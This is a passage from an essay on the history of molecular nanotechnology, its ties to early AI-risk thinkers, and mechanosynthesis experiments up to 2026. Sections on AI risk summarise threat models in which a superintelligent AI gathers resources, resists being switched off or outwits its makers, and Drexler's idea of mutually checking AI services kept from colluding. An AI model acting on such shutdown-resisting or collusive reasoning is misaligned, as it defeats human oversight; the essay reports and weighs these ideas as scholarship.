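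Drexler still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, though beyond the tools of the day. Phoenix said that one could result only from deliberate and difficult engineering, and that he worried more about factories producing non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantities and setting off an arms race.

University of Toronto Magazine went further and reported that Drexler had "consigned the 'grey goo' scenario to myth". It gave one of the paper's arguments, that the chemicals in nature are too varied for a replicator to feed on everything. That argument counts against a machine that eats all living things, but is less reassuring about one that eats only grass, which would still do serious harm. The difficulty of building a replicator also protects people better against accidents than against someone who sets out to build one.

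In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler called his programme atomically precise manufacturing, because people no longer understood what he meant by "nanotechnology" and associated "assembler" with swarms. The new name describes a product with every atom in its intended place, but doesn't specify what sort of machine makes it. Chemists already make small molecules this precisely, as biologists do proteins, so Drexler could present their work as progress towards his goal. He still expected factories full of tiny machines to make large objects cheaply.

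Drexler's renaming was therefore mostly a clarification, which he needed because he had lost the argument over what "nanotechnology" meant. But he did retreat on how much the machines could make. In 1986 he had written that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". The name he chose in 2013 implies precision, but it does not imply that every stable material can be made, a claim Moriarty had rightly attacked.

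## People and organisations that link nanotechnology to AI risk

Drexler's side lost the contest for federal research money, but his ideas reached a small group of people who were also thinking about machines more intelligent than humans. Some of them later started the first organisations devoted to AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some were his close colleagues, while others had only read the same books and mailing lists.

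### Minsky, MIT and the Foresight Institute

Drexler worked among AI researchers before most chemists had heard of him. When *Engines of Creation* came out in 1986, he was a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Marvin Minsky had co-founded. Minsky wrote the book's foreword and later supervised Drexler's doctorate. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science had rejected Drexler's plan of study, so he took the degree through the Media Lab.

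Minsky links nanotechnology more closely to AI research than to AI risk. He spent his career trying to build intelligent machines and did not campaign about their dangers, though he had thought about them. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists a 1984 text by Minsky among early discussions of how a machine might obey its instructions and still do what nobody wanted. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, the main AI risk organisation.

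Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. According to *Nanotech and AI*, a post the institute published about twenty years after its first conference, people at its meetings had always asked whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. Drexler had predicted in *Engines of Creation* that automated design systems would produce machinery too complex for human engineers. The post's writer thought this had come true so quickly that everybody took it for granted. Engineers do rely on design software, but Drexler had in mind much more than software that helps an engineer, and nobody had yet made the machinery he had predicted.

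### Newsgroups and mailing lists

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall worked on both nanotechnology and AI. He founded the newsgroup sci.nanotech on Usenet, a network of discussion boards older than the web, and moderated it for ten years. He later debated Richard Jones at Nottingham. In 2007 he published *Beyond AI*, a book about giving machines a conscience, and in 2009 he became president of the Foresight Institute.

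The Extropian mailing list, launched in 1991, mattered more for AI risk. The Extropians were a loose movement that wanted to use technology to live far longer and become more intelligent. Many were interested in cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that later medicine can repair them, and they saw molecular machines as the best candidate for the repairs. Hal Finney's 2001 post about Smalley, for example, had "nano and cryonics" in its subject line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote to the list. Muehlhauser credits its members with many ideas that the two later developed in public.

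The list's contribution is hard to check because subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and Muehlhauser could publish only the messages from 1998 onwards. A shared forum is also weaker evidence of influence than a shared employer, because subscribers read the same arguments but did not always accept them.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and programmer, describes in his autobiographical essay *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) how he began to worry about nanotechnology in his late teens. He had grown up believing that people who opposed new technology were nearly always wrong. In 1997 or 1998, he joined a debate about whether defenders could keep up with attackers once both had molecular nanotechnology. Some people thought walls of diamond would make defence easy. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear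 weapon, and that people could not secure even computer networks, where they control every bit. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive.

He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology. He had already planned to build AI, and his fear of nanotechnology gave him another reason to do so.

In late 1998 he told the list that he wanted to move fast on AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected gray goo within a few years of 2000 and thought that trying to slow nanotechnology down would only hand it to Saddam Hussein. Billy Brown replied that he had never found gray goo plausible. Brown argued that even a specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so people would have to design such machines in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest. His answer to gray goo is better than Smalley's because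 it gives a reason to doubt a sudden catastrophe even if assemblers are possible.

In a March 1999 message, which another subscriber quoted in reply, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. The table shows how his dates changed over the next eighteen months. The last row comes from the Singularity Institute's introduction to its work. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces that introduction at length.

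| Date of text | When nanotechnology becomes deadly | When AI surpasses humans |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | War before 2015, in 2003 at the earliest | Most realistically 2020, at best 2006 |
| Early 2000 | Perhaps about 2005 | Target of 2010, preferably 2005 |
| October 2000 | No date | Between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |

In 1999 he estimated that the war would come about five years before the AI. He expected to lose the race, and wrote that he was therefore not being choosy about what kind of superhuman intelligence came out of it.

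The 2010 date comes from Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which uses "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He planned to write a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent. He gave 2010 as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as the most likely date. By October the institute was giving about the same date as its best guess. Yudkowsky attributed his new optimism to a better understanding of how to build a seed AI, but it is suspicious that the guess had moved to the date his strategy needed.

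He also planned for losing the race. He thought war with nanotechnological weapons was far more likely than gray goo, and that either could kill everyone. He therefore proposed designing space stations in advance, so that some people would survive, and designing an AI that could make up for its crudeness with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide.

The plan took Drexler's programme for granted. Yudkowsky remarked that people had once argued about whether anyone could form chemical bonds by mechanical manipulation, and that somebody had now done it. He probably meant Lee and Ho's 1999 experiment with carbon monoxide, which gave little reason to expect weapons built by assemblers around 2005. By July 2000 he was more cautious about manufacturing. In a discussion titled "No nanotech before AI", he suggested that the first products might need teams of engineers watching for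 errors and might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with prices falling tenfold each year or so. At that rate, reaching a dollar a kilogram would take roughly six to nine years.

### The Singularity Institute

*The Plan to Singularity* called for a non-profit organisation, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its link to Drexler was at first intellectual. Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". He also advised making sure that the assembler company Zyvex knew who his group was, and said that an endorsement from Drexler might help. This advice suggests that he did not have close ties to either.

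There is less evidence of shared funding. Yudkowsky thought he needed around $100,000 to begin, and looked to private foundations and Silicon Valley millionaires. The Atkinses paid for much of the early work. The personal ties came later. Drexler and Peterson both spoke at the first Singularity Summit, which the institute helped to organise at Stanford in 2006.

In January 2001 Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument for hurrying, in a message to a list member who favoured nanotechnology and feared AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI was "much less risky than nanotechnology". He thought he knew how to build what he called a Friendly AI, one that would reliably be benevolent, but he saw no way of developing nanotechnology that did not end in a short war. He added that a Friendly AI would help people to handle nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would make AI more dangerous, because anyone with a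 powerful enough computer could create an AI without understanding it. He put humanity's chances as a product:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders succeed)

The formula gives humanity no chance of survival if nanotechnology comes first. It also does not show that hurrying, which makes AI more likely to come first, may make its builders less likely to succeed. Suppose that Friendly AI is possible, and that haste raises the chance of AI coming first from 50 to 80 per cent but cuts the builders' chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent. The chance of survival then falls from 30 to 24 per cent. Yudkowsky could ignore this trade-off only because he was confident of succeeding.

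Drexler's ideas also affected which route to superhuman intelligence Yudkowsky preferred. Some list members wanted to "upload" human minds by copying them into computers. Yudkowsky objected that uploading needed advanced nanotechnology, which would arrive after nanotechnological weapons, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was then developing.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI

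Yudkowsky came to see AI as the greater danger in stages between 2000 and 2003. In 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, as he recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008). In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long design for a benevolent AI. He still thought of friendliness as a precaution then, and was not sure that a superintelligence could devote itself to something worthless.

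In his September 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes the last step. While writing a science fiction story about a mindless device that physically forces certain outcomes, he compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this kind predicts the likely results of possible actions and picks the action whose results score highest on some measure. If its makers choose the wrong measure, greater intelligence only makes it better at producing the wrong result. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity while turning everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

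Yudkowsky admits in the essay that he is unsure of the order of events, or even the year. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, his and Ruby's guide to these essays, puts the final change in 2003. His messages from 1998 to 2001 are better evidence than his memory, and they clearly show that he urged people to build AI before nanotechnology and thought AI was the safer of the two.

The argument for fearing AI that Yudkowsky had reached by 2003 does not mention nanotechnology. If assemblers are impossible, his 2001 case for hurrying to build AI fails, but the later argument is unaffected. Critics who treat AI risk as a by-product of the nanotechnology scare therefore have the history partly backwards, because fear of nanotechnology originally made Yudkowsky want AI sooner.

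### Bostrom's ranking of the dangers

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, did much to bring these subjects into universities. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks", published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed possible sudden catastrophes roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and an accident with gray goo sixth.

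Bostrom reached a similar conclusion to Yudkowsky's, that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. In the passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, he argues that a superintelligence could help to build defences against dangerous replicators, which would shorten the period in which people had none, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. He accepted that superintelligence had its own dangers but thought that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway.

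Humanity may have to face the danger from AI eventually, but the danger may be smaller if researchers have longer to prepare, which weakens the argument for hurrying to build AI before nanotechnology. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom weighed the advantage of getting AI first against the need for time to learn how to control it. The argument for hurrying is also much weaker if assemblers are impossible or a century away.

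According to Muehlhauser's timeline, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988, before either man, that people might need to rush towards AI, despite its dangers, because it could help against other threats to human survival.

Bostrom's paper is evidence that the nanotechnology and AI risk communities shared people as well as ideas. He presented the material at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and in his acknowledgements he thanked Robert Freitas, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and Mike Treder. In 2002 Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Like the Singularity Institute, it warned of a technology that did not yet exist, but its subject was nanofactories rather than AI.

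### Drexler's own view of AI

Drexler spent much of the 2010s at the University of Oxford, where he became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. This is the strongest institutional link between molecular nanotechnology and AI risk, but Drexler used the position to dispute part of the usual case for AI risk.

In the best-known version of the argument for AI risk, which Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence*, a single AI improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. Whatever its final goal, it has reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, since both help it reach that goal. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that AI need not develop this way. He described a growing collection of "services", systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or proposing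 a design for a bridge, with limited time and resources. Together, they could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could.

The main step in the report's argument is that developers can use separate services to automate the jobs involved in improving AI, such as gathering data, proposing new algorithms, training models and testing them. Progress can then speed up greatly without any one system rewriting itself or pursuing goals in the wider world. Drexler also thought people could use powerful systems to check each other, provided they trained the systems differently and limited the information each one had, so that the systems had little opportunity to collude.

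Drexler did not claim that this made AI safe. People could misuse the services or use them to build the dangerous kind of agent. His nanofactory had left a similar gap, because its owner might still use it to build replicators. In both cases he made a good argument that the dangerous version is unnecessary, but that does not show that nobody will build it.

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that developers have an incentive to build AI agents, because an AI that can act for itself is more useful than one that only answers questions and can learn more by choosing its own actions. Companies have since sold AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, as his argument implied, although people still choose most of the tasks.

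Drexler disagreed with the pessimists long before 2019. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay on the singularity that Drexler expected superhuman machines and thought them a threat, but believed people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement would not work. In his 2025 essay "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", Drexler argued that people expect intelligent systems to seek their own survival because every intelligence they know evolved by natural selection, whereas developers select AI systems for doing useful tasks. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will behave like an animal, but it is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's argument about optimization processes. That argument does not require the AI to want anything in the human sense, only to be good at bringing about a result that its makers specified badly.

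The Foresight Institute, which began with nanotechnology, has also moved into funding AI safety research, including work on computer security and on cooperation among several AI systems. Its staff includes the manager of an "AI Node" in Berlin. The grants are a direct financial link between the two fields, but they came decades after the main arguments and cannot have produced them.

### Worries about AI that owe nothing to nanotechnology

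Much of the argument about AI risk is older than Drexler's 1981 paper. Muehlhauser's timeline starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines might replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth and recommended giving up machines. In 1951 Alan Turing described how intelligent computers might learn, improve and then take control.

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the central step. He published it in full in 1965, though Muehlhauser finds an earlier version in 1959. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent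 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. By 1970 he was arguing that people could not rely on switching the machine off, because it would outwit them.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people cannot easily interrupt a running machine, they must be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had also pointed out that people want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, although the two conflict. In 1974 Laszlo Versenyi argued, in a passage reproduced in the comments on Muehlhauser's timeline, that building in all human purposes would require almost infinite knowledge of what people want, now and in every possible future situation. Yudkowsky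 later raised a very similar worry about badly chosen measures.

These writers' arguments did not depend on assemblers. Muehlhauser chose texts that anticipated ideas he already considered important, so his timeline makes the history look more continuous than it probably was. But anyone can check the dates, and he had a good reason for collecting them, which was to learn how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently.

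Most of the machine-learning researchers who have warned about AI since the 2010s came to the subject through their own field. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers after large language models convinced him that machines might surpass people much sooner than he had thought. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalls asking another pioneer, Yoshua Bengio, about unfriendly AI at a conference in 2014. Bengio jokingly asked whether he was a journalist, then said such worries were very far off. One person's memory is weak evidence, but it fits what Bengio has said about changing his mind as the systems improved. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

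However, their concern is only partly independent. By 2023 *Superintelligence* had been in print for nine years, and many researchers had heard its arguments at conferences or from colleagues. They had their own evidence that AI was improving quickly, but some of their reasons for expecting it to escape control came from Good and Wiener, and others from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### What a shared origin can show

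Yudkowsky reached his view of optimization while writing a science fiction story, but readers can judge the view without judging the story. They need to ask whether a system that is very good at reaching a target will do harm when its makers choose the wrong target. The answer does not depend on whether the idea came from a novelist, a chemist or the Extropian list.

Where a belief came from matters more when people use agreement as evidence. Suppose one careful person's belief in a claim doubles the odds that it is true. If ten people reach the belief independently, the odds rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them took it from the tenth, the odds only double. So when several people from the Foresight Institute and the Extropian list agree about a danger, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be. People who already found such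 dangers plausible were also more likely to join these groups. But Good and Wiener are independent sources, and so are Hinton and Bengio to the extent that they relied on their own evidence.

This is also a problem for Drexler's defenders. If Smalley's arguments were bad and the chemists who agreed with him merely trusted his reputation, their agreement added little evidence against assemblers. But that would not be evidence that specialists who doubt AI risk are making the same mistake.

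The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), about a book on AI that Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes him as having once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review mentions this alongside Malthus's warnings about population and the fear of computer failures in 2000. Yudkowsky's early forecasts are a reason to distrust the dates he gives for AI, and perhaps his confidence in general. They are much weaker evidence against the intelligence explosion, which Good had described before Yudkowsky was born.

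## Which verdicts held up: experiments from 2003 to 2026

Experiments could test much of what Drexler and Smalley argued about. A nanofactory needs tools that make and break strong bonds at chosen spots by pushing and pulling, without a liquid and with almost no mistakes. Since 2003 experimenters have made and broken such bonds at chosen spots in a vacuum, but they work slowly, with a few kinds of atom, and make far too many mistakes for a factory.

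### Pushing single atoms, 2003–2017

In May 2003, seven months before *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University reported removing single silicon atoms from a crystal with an atomic force microscope. This instrument works much like a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), but it measures the force between its tip and the surface instead of an electric current. The researchers pressed the tip gently into a chosen atom in the top layer and drew back, and the atom came out while its neighbours stayed in place. They also filled a hole in the surface with an atom from the tip. They applied no voltage, so the push itself must have broken the bonds, which were strong and of the same general kind as those in diamond.

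In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and others in the Osaka group reported a more elaborate version, this time at room temperature. When they gently pressed the tip against a layer of tin on silicon, the atom at the end of the tip changed places with the atom beneath it. By repeating the swap, they wrote the letters "Si" in silicon atoms among the tin.

Both experiments used a single tip and no liquid, which counts against Smalley on two points. They gave Drexler less support, because a swap replaces one atom in an existing layer with another and builds nothing on top of it. The experimenters also didn't know how the atoms at the end of their tip were arranged. They could change the tip by touching it to the surface but couldn't choose the result, and a reaction that has to go the same way every time needs a known reactant.

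Moriarty, who had asked Phoenix for a proof of principle, tried to produce one himself. In 2008 a British research council gave him about £1.7 million over five years to investigate diamond mechanosynthesis. His group used force alone to switch pairs of silicon atoms from one position to another, but did not get as far as placing carbon on diamond. In 2017 Taleana Huff and colleagues in Canada carried a hydrogen atom on a probe tip and bonded it to a chosen silicon atom by mechanical contact, which gave them a way to erase mistakes in atomic patterns. Huff later joined the company that has taken mechanosynthesis furthest.

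### Turning the microscope round

That company is CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. It began as Nanofactory Corporation. Damian Allis, who co-wrote the 2005 carbon tool paper with Drexler, joined in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, bought the company in 2017. Allis gives this history in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his blog, Somewhereville. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the company's main papers.

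Its researchers dealt with the unknown tip by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface. In an STM, electrons jump the gap between the two mostly where they are closest, so the sharper side produces an image of the other. Normally a sharp tip images a flat surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe using sharp molecules on the surface to image a blunt tip.

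The researchers etch a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres high and heat it to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top. One terrace they measured was 66 nanometres long and 30 wide. They build on this terrace and can renew it at least a dozen times by reheating the pyramid.

Each tool is a molecule with a cage of ten atoms, arranged as in a fragment of diamond but with germanium in place of one carbon. Three legs end in oxygen atoms that bond to the silicon wafer and hold the cage upright. On top of the germanium is a pair of carbon atoms, capped with an iodine atom for protection. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an earlier design that carried a single carbon atom with two hydrogens instead.

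As the blunt tip passes over the wafer, every upright molecule produces its own image of the terrace. The operator can use one molecule as a tool, then inspect the result with an unused one nearby. Molecules that land in the wrong position give poor images, so the operator can avoid them.

Barrera and colleagues first used this arrangement to remove hydrogen from a terrace they had capped with it. They work at 4.4 kelvin in a very high vacuum. A voltage of about four volts knocks the iodine off one molecule, leaving an exposed carbon atom with a spare bond that makes it highly reactive. The operator lines up this carbon atom with a chosen hydrogen atom and sets the voltage to zero. The tip then moves 0.2 nanometres towards the molecule and back. If nothing has changed, the tip repeats the movement, going 0.05 nanometres further each time. In the example they illustrate, the hydrogen came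 away at 0.35 nanometres.

This worked in 27 of 28 trials. Their calculations explain why the cold doesn't prevent the reaction. When the two sides are further apart, the hydrogen has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. At room temperature, that is about 46 times the thermal energy *kT*, and the rate formula used earlier gives a crossing time of about five months. At 4.4 kelvin, the barrier is more than 3,000 times *kT*, and the atom would never cross it. Bringing the two sides closer lowers the barrier until it disappears, and the reaction then releases about 2 electronvolts.

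The tool ends in a reactive pair of carbon atoms, like the one Musgrave, Merkle and colleagues modelled in 1991. The result also meets Moriarty's first demand of 2004, though the molecule stands on the surface and the hydrogen comes off the tip. He had dismissed the idea of a basic cycle within five years, and the hydrogen step alone took 21 years.

### One carbon transfer from start to finish

In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms as well as removing them. Its researchers again started with hydrogen-capped silicon and prepared a site by exposing two silicon atoms on either side of a shallow trough in the surface. They chose a tool, removed its iodine, and brought the site towards it until the upper carbon atom bonded to one of the exposed silicon atoms.

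At that moment the pair of carbon atoms was attached to the tool's germanium atom below and to the silicon above. This is what Smalley meant by "sticky fingers". When the operator pulled the two sides apart, one of the bonds had to break, and it was nearly always the bond to germanium. The carbon pair then leaned across the trough and bonded to the second exposed silicon atom, which left it fixed at both ends. The spent tool stayed behind on the wafer. Future Timeline (2026) explains that the tool carries the fragment as part of its own structure, so it doesn't have to pick up an atom and drop it as tweezers would.

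The researchers had calculated the strengths of the two competing bonds beforehand, getting 5.200 electronvolts for germanium–carbon and 5.139 for silicon–carbon. These values are nearly equal, and the difference, if anything, favours the wrong outcome. The calculation used small model molecules, and a bond's total energy is only a rough guide to which of two bonds breaks first when pulled. Still, a designer could not have predicted from this calculation that the tool would work, which supports the National Research Council's 2006 doubts about prediction.

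The transfer produced the intended structure in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). A second tool could then add another pair to the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms, which nobody had reported on silicon before. This step matters more than the first placement because a factory has to add to structures it has already made. The success rate fell to 27 of 32 (84 per cent) for the hardest structure. One error recurred when the team tried to build a second four-atom chain beside an existing one, probably because the new fragment sometimes joined the wrong chain or its neighbour. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms, from nine transfers.

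Smalley's claim that a machine needs a separate finger for each neighbouring atom is wrong for these reactions because the crystal holds the neighbours in place, as Drexler's side had said in 2001. However, the site is an open, flat surface, the easiest place to reach. Nobody has tried the reaction that Moriarty and Phoenix argued about, in which two tools approach the same spot at right angles.

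### The same tool on bare silicon

Smalley wrote in his last letter that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. The company's third main paper (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*) shows a case where he was half right.

They used the same tool on a silicon terrace without the hydrogen cap. It left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the crystal instead. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three positions. The team could therefore plan only about five steps in a row, and it found some of the structures in the paper by luck.

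The hydrogen cap seems to make the difference. On hydrogen-capped silicon, the tool pulled out a silicon atom about once in 351 interactions. On the bare surface, the three bonds that hold each silicon atom can break one after another, and each is less than half as strong as the bond between carbon and germanium.

Blue and colleagues then tried to make the unwanted reaction reliable. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which by their calculation strengthened the tool's own bond from 5.213 to 5.488 electronvolts, and they shortened the legs so that the molecule could stand in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left carbon behind. They credit the improvement to replacing the single atom, which is plausible, but they also changed the legs, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

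With this tool they removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to cut an L-shaped trench. Sometimes a pull dislodged a second atom and left it loose on the surface, so the perfect score means only that every pull removed silicon and none put carbon into the surface. Once, they found the loose atom in the next image and removed it with another tool, a first crude example of error correction.

These results support both men. Smalley was right that holding the reactants in position does not determine which reaction happens, since the same tool with the same motion gave two outcomes about equally often. Drexler had answered that a designer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or the product. Here a hydrogen cap shifted the results toward one outcome and a new tool shifted them toward the other. Both changes stayed within carbon, hydrogen, germanium and silicon, so the results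 do not show how often Drexler's advice would work with other elements.

### Who paid, and who has checked

The Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company funded the work. Blue and colleagues declare that they all work or have worked for the company and that it hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. They also declare that it withholds the underlying data as intellectual property, although academics may request some of it. The company has filed patents.

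These interests do not make the results wrong, but outsiders have little besides the published images to check them against. The images show where electrons flow, not which elements are present, and Blue and colleagues say they cannot tell from the images exactly how the carbon atoms are bonded. The team identifies structures by comparing images with simulations and by noting how a tool's own imaging changes once it has lost its carbon or picked up an atom.

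The company also made the same structures by a different method. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on bare silicon and found the same three arrangements of a carbon pair. This is a good check on the identification because the two methods should produce different errors, but it is not an independent replication because the same company did both experiments.

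The German Physical Society (DPG) included the company's talks on removing hydrogen and silicon in the programme of its 2026 meeting. Thanabalasingam (2026), in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, an abstract for a physics congress in Ottawa that June, listed the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. As of early October 2026, none of the three main papers appears to have been published in a journal, and no other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments. Outside comment has come mostly from technology writers and from people who already hoped for molecular manufacturing. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, an article on the engineering site Hackaday, noted that the work was still at the pre-publication stage and was not yet a molecular assembler.

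Other groups have had similar ideas. The U.S. Department of Energy backed a project with the University of California, Los Angeles, in which a reactive molecule fixed to a surface would pull stray atoms off a microscope tip until the tip had a perfect point. The department's description of the project gives aims but no results. In 2023 Bothra, Gimzewski and colleagues published a study of moving single gold atoms with a carbon radical on a surface. So the method is not unique to one company, and a well-equipped laboratory that could make the molecules should be able to test the claims.

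Allis writes on his blog that the company has resolved the debate over feasibility. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an assessment for people interested in cryonics, more cautiously concludes that in these limited systems fat fingers and sticky fingers were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". That judgement is fair if the results are replicated. They would then show that positional chemistry can work, but not that it is general enough to build machines.

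### From eighteen atoms to a factory

Drexler told Smalley that positional control would allow about a million reactions a second, with the reliability of switching in a computer. The experiments are still far from that speed and reliability.

If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one failure spoils the product, the chance that *n* steps all succeed is *p^n*. The table applies this formula to the company's figures and to the one error in 10^15 operations that Drexler calculated for his arm's positioning. Silicon removal had no failures in 163 attempts, but the table uses a cautious success rate of 98.2 per cent because a tool that failed 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a run.

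| Reaction | Success per step | Steps in a row at even odds | Chance of a thousand in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pair on bare silicon | 54% | 1 | Effectively zero |
| Carbon pair on capped silicon | 93% | 9 | 3 in 10^32 |
| Silicon removal, cautious figure | 98.2% | 38 | About 1 in 100 million |
| Drexler's arm, calculated | All but 1 in 10^15 | About 7 × 10^14 | Practically certain |

If each transfer succeeds 93 per cent of the time, nine in a row succeed about half the time, so the 18-atom pattern is close to the method's limit without repairs.

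If the operator could detect, undo and retry every failed transfer, a thousand steps would take only about 1,075 attempts. The microscope can already inspect each step, but nobody has shown that a failed carbon transfer leaves a site that can be cleaned and reused. The company's one example of a repair involved a loose silicon atom on a different surface.

Speed is a separate problem, because each transfer involves finding a tool, removing its cap, lining it up, approaching in steps and scanning the site again. If a transfer takes ten minutes, the microscope is about 600 million times slower than a megahertz device. The arm in *Nanosystems* contains about four million atoms, and adding them two at a time at this rate would take about 38 years.

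Chemistry does not seem to limit the speed. Once the barrier has gone, an atom should cross in about the time of one vibration, far less than a microsecond. The delay comes from imaging and from moving a large instrument carefully. Drexler's speed figure assumed a tiny arm that repeats a known motion without imaging. Nobody has built one, so his claim about speed remains untested. His reliability figure would be hard to test even with such an arm. Showing an error rate below one in 10^15 takes about 3 × 10^15 trials without a failure, and a single device running at a megahertz would need 95 years.

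The cold also makes the task easier than it would be in a factory. By the formula for the shaking arm, cooling to 4.4 kelvin cuts the typical error to about an eighth of its value at room temperature. Liquid helium therefore provides much of the precision that Drexler's design has to get from stiffness. The hundred silicon removals at 77 kelvin are encouraging because cooling to that temperature only halves the error. The Osaka group's swaps show that some positional chemistry works at room temperature.

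The tools also work only once. In Drexler's cycle, the empty tip is reloaded, whereas the Ottawa operators move on to a fresh molecule among thousands that have landed at random. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine tools that could build diamond and recharge one another, using only carbon, germanium and hydrogen. The experiments so far cover a few of the simplest reactions of this kind, on silicon. Nobody has yet recharged and reused a tool, placed carbon on diamond by this method, or made a moving part.

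### Proteins, DNA and molecular machines

Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, has done much better, mostly through the work of people who were not trying to build assemblers.

In November 2003, days before the letters appeared, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington reported Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold unknown in nature. They designed it on a computer and then made it. Its actual shape matched the design to within about 0.12 nanometres, less than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. No system reliably predicted the shapes of natural proteins until the AI system AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, of Google DeepMind, for prediction.

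Protein designers have since made enzymes and parts that resemble machinery. In 2022 Baker's group reported designed protein rings that fit around designed protein axles. Images showed the rings in several rotational positions, which suggests that they turn, but only through random jostling, since nothing drives them. The same year, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine that used a designed protein particle. This work fits Whitesides's advice to adapt what biology already offers.

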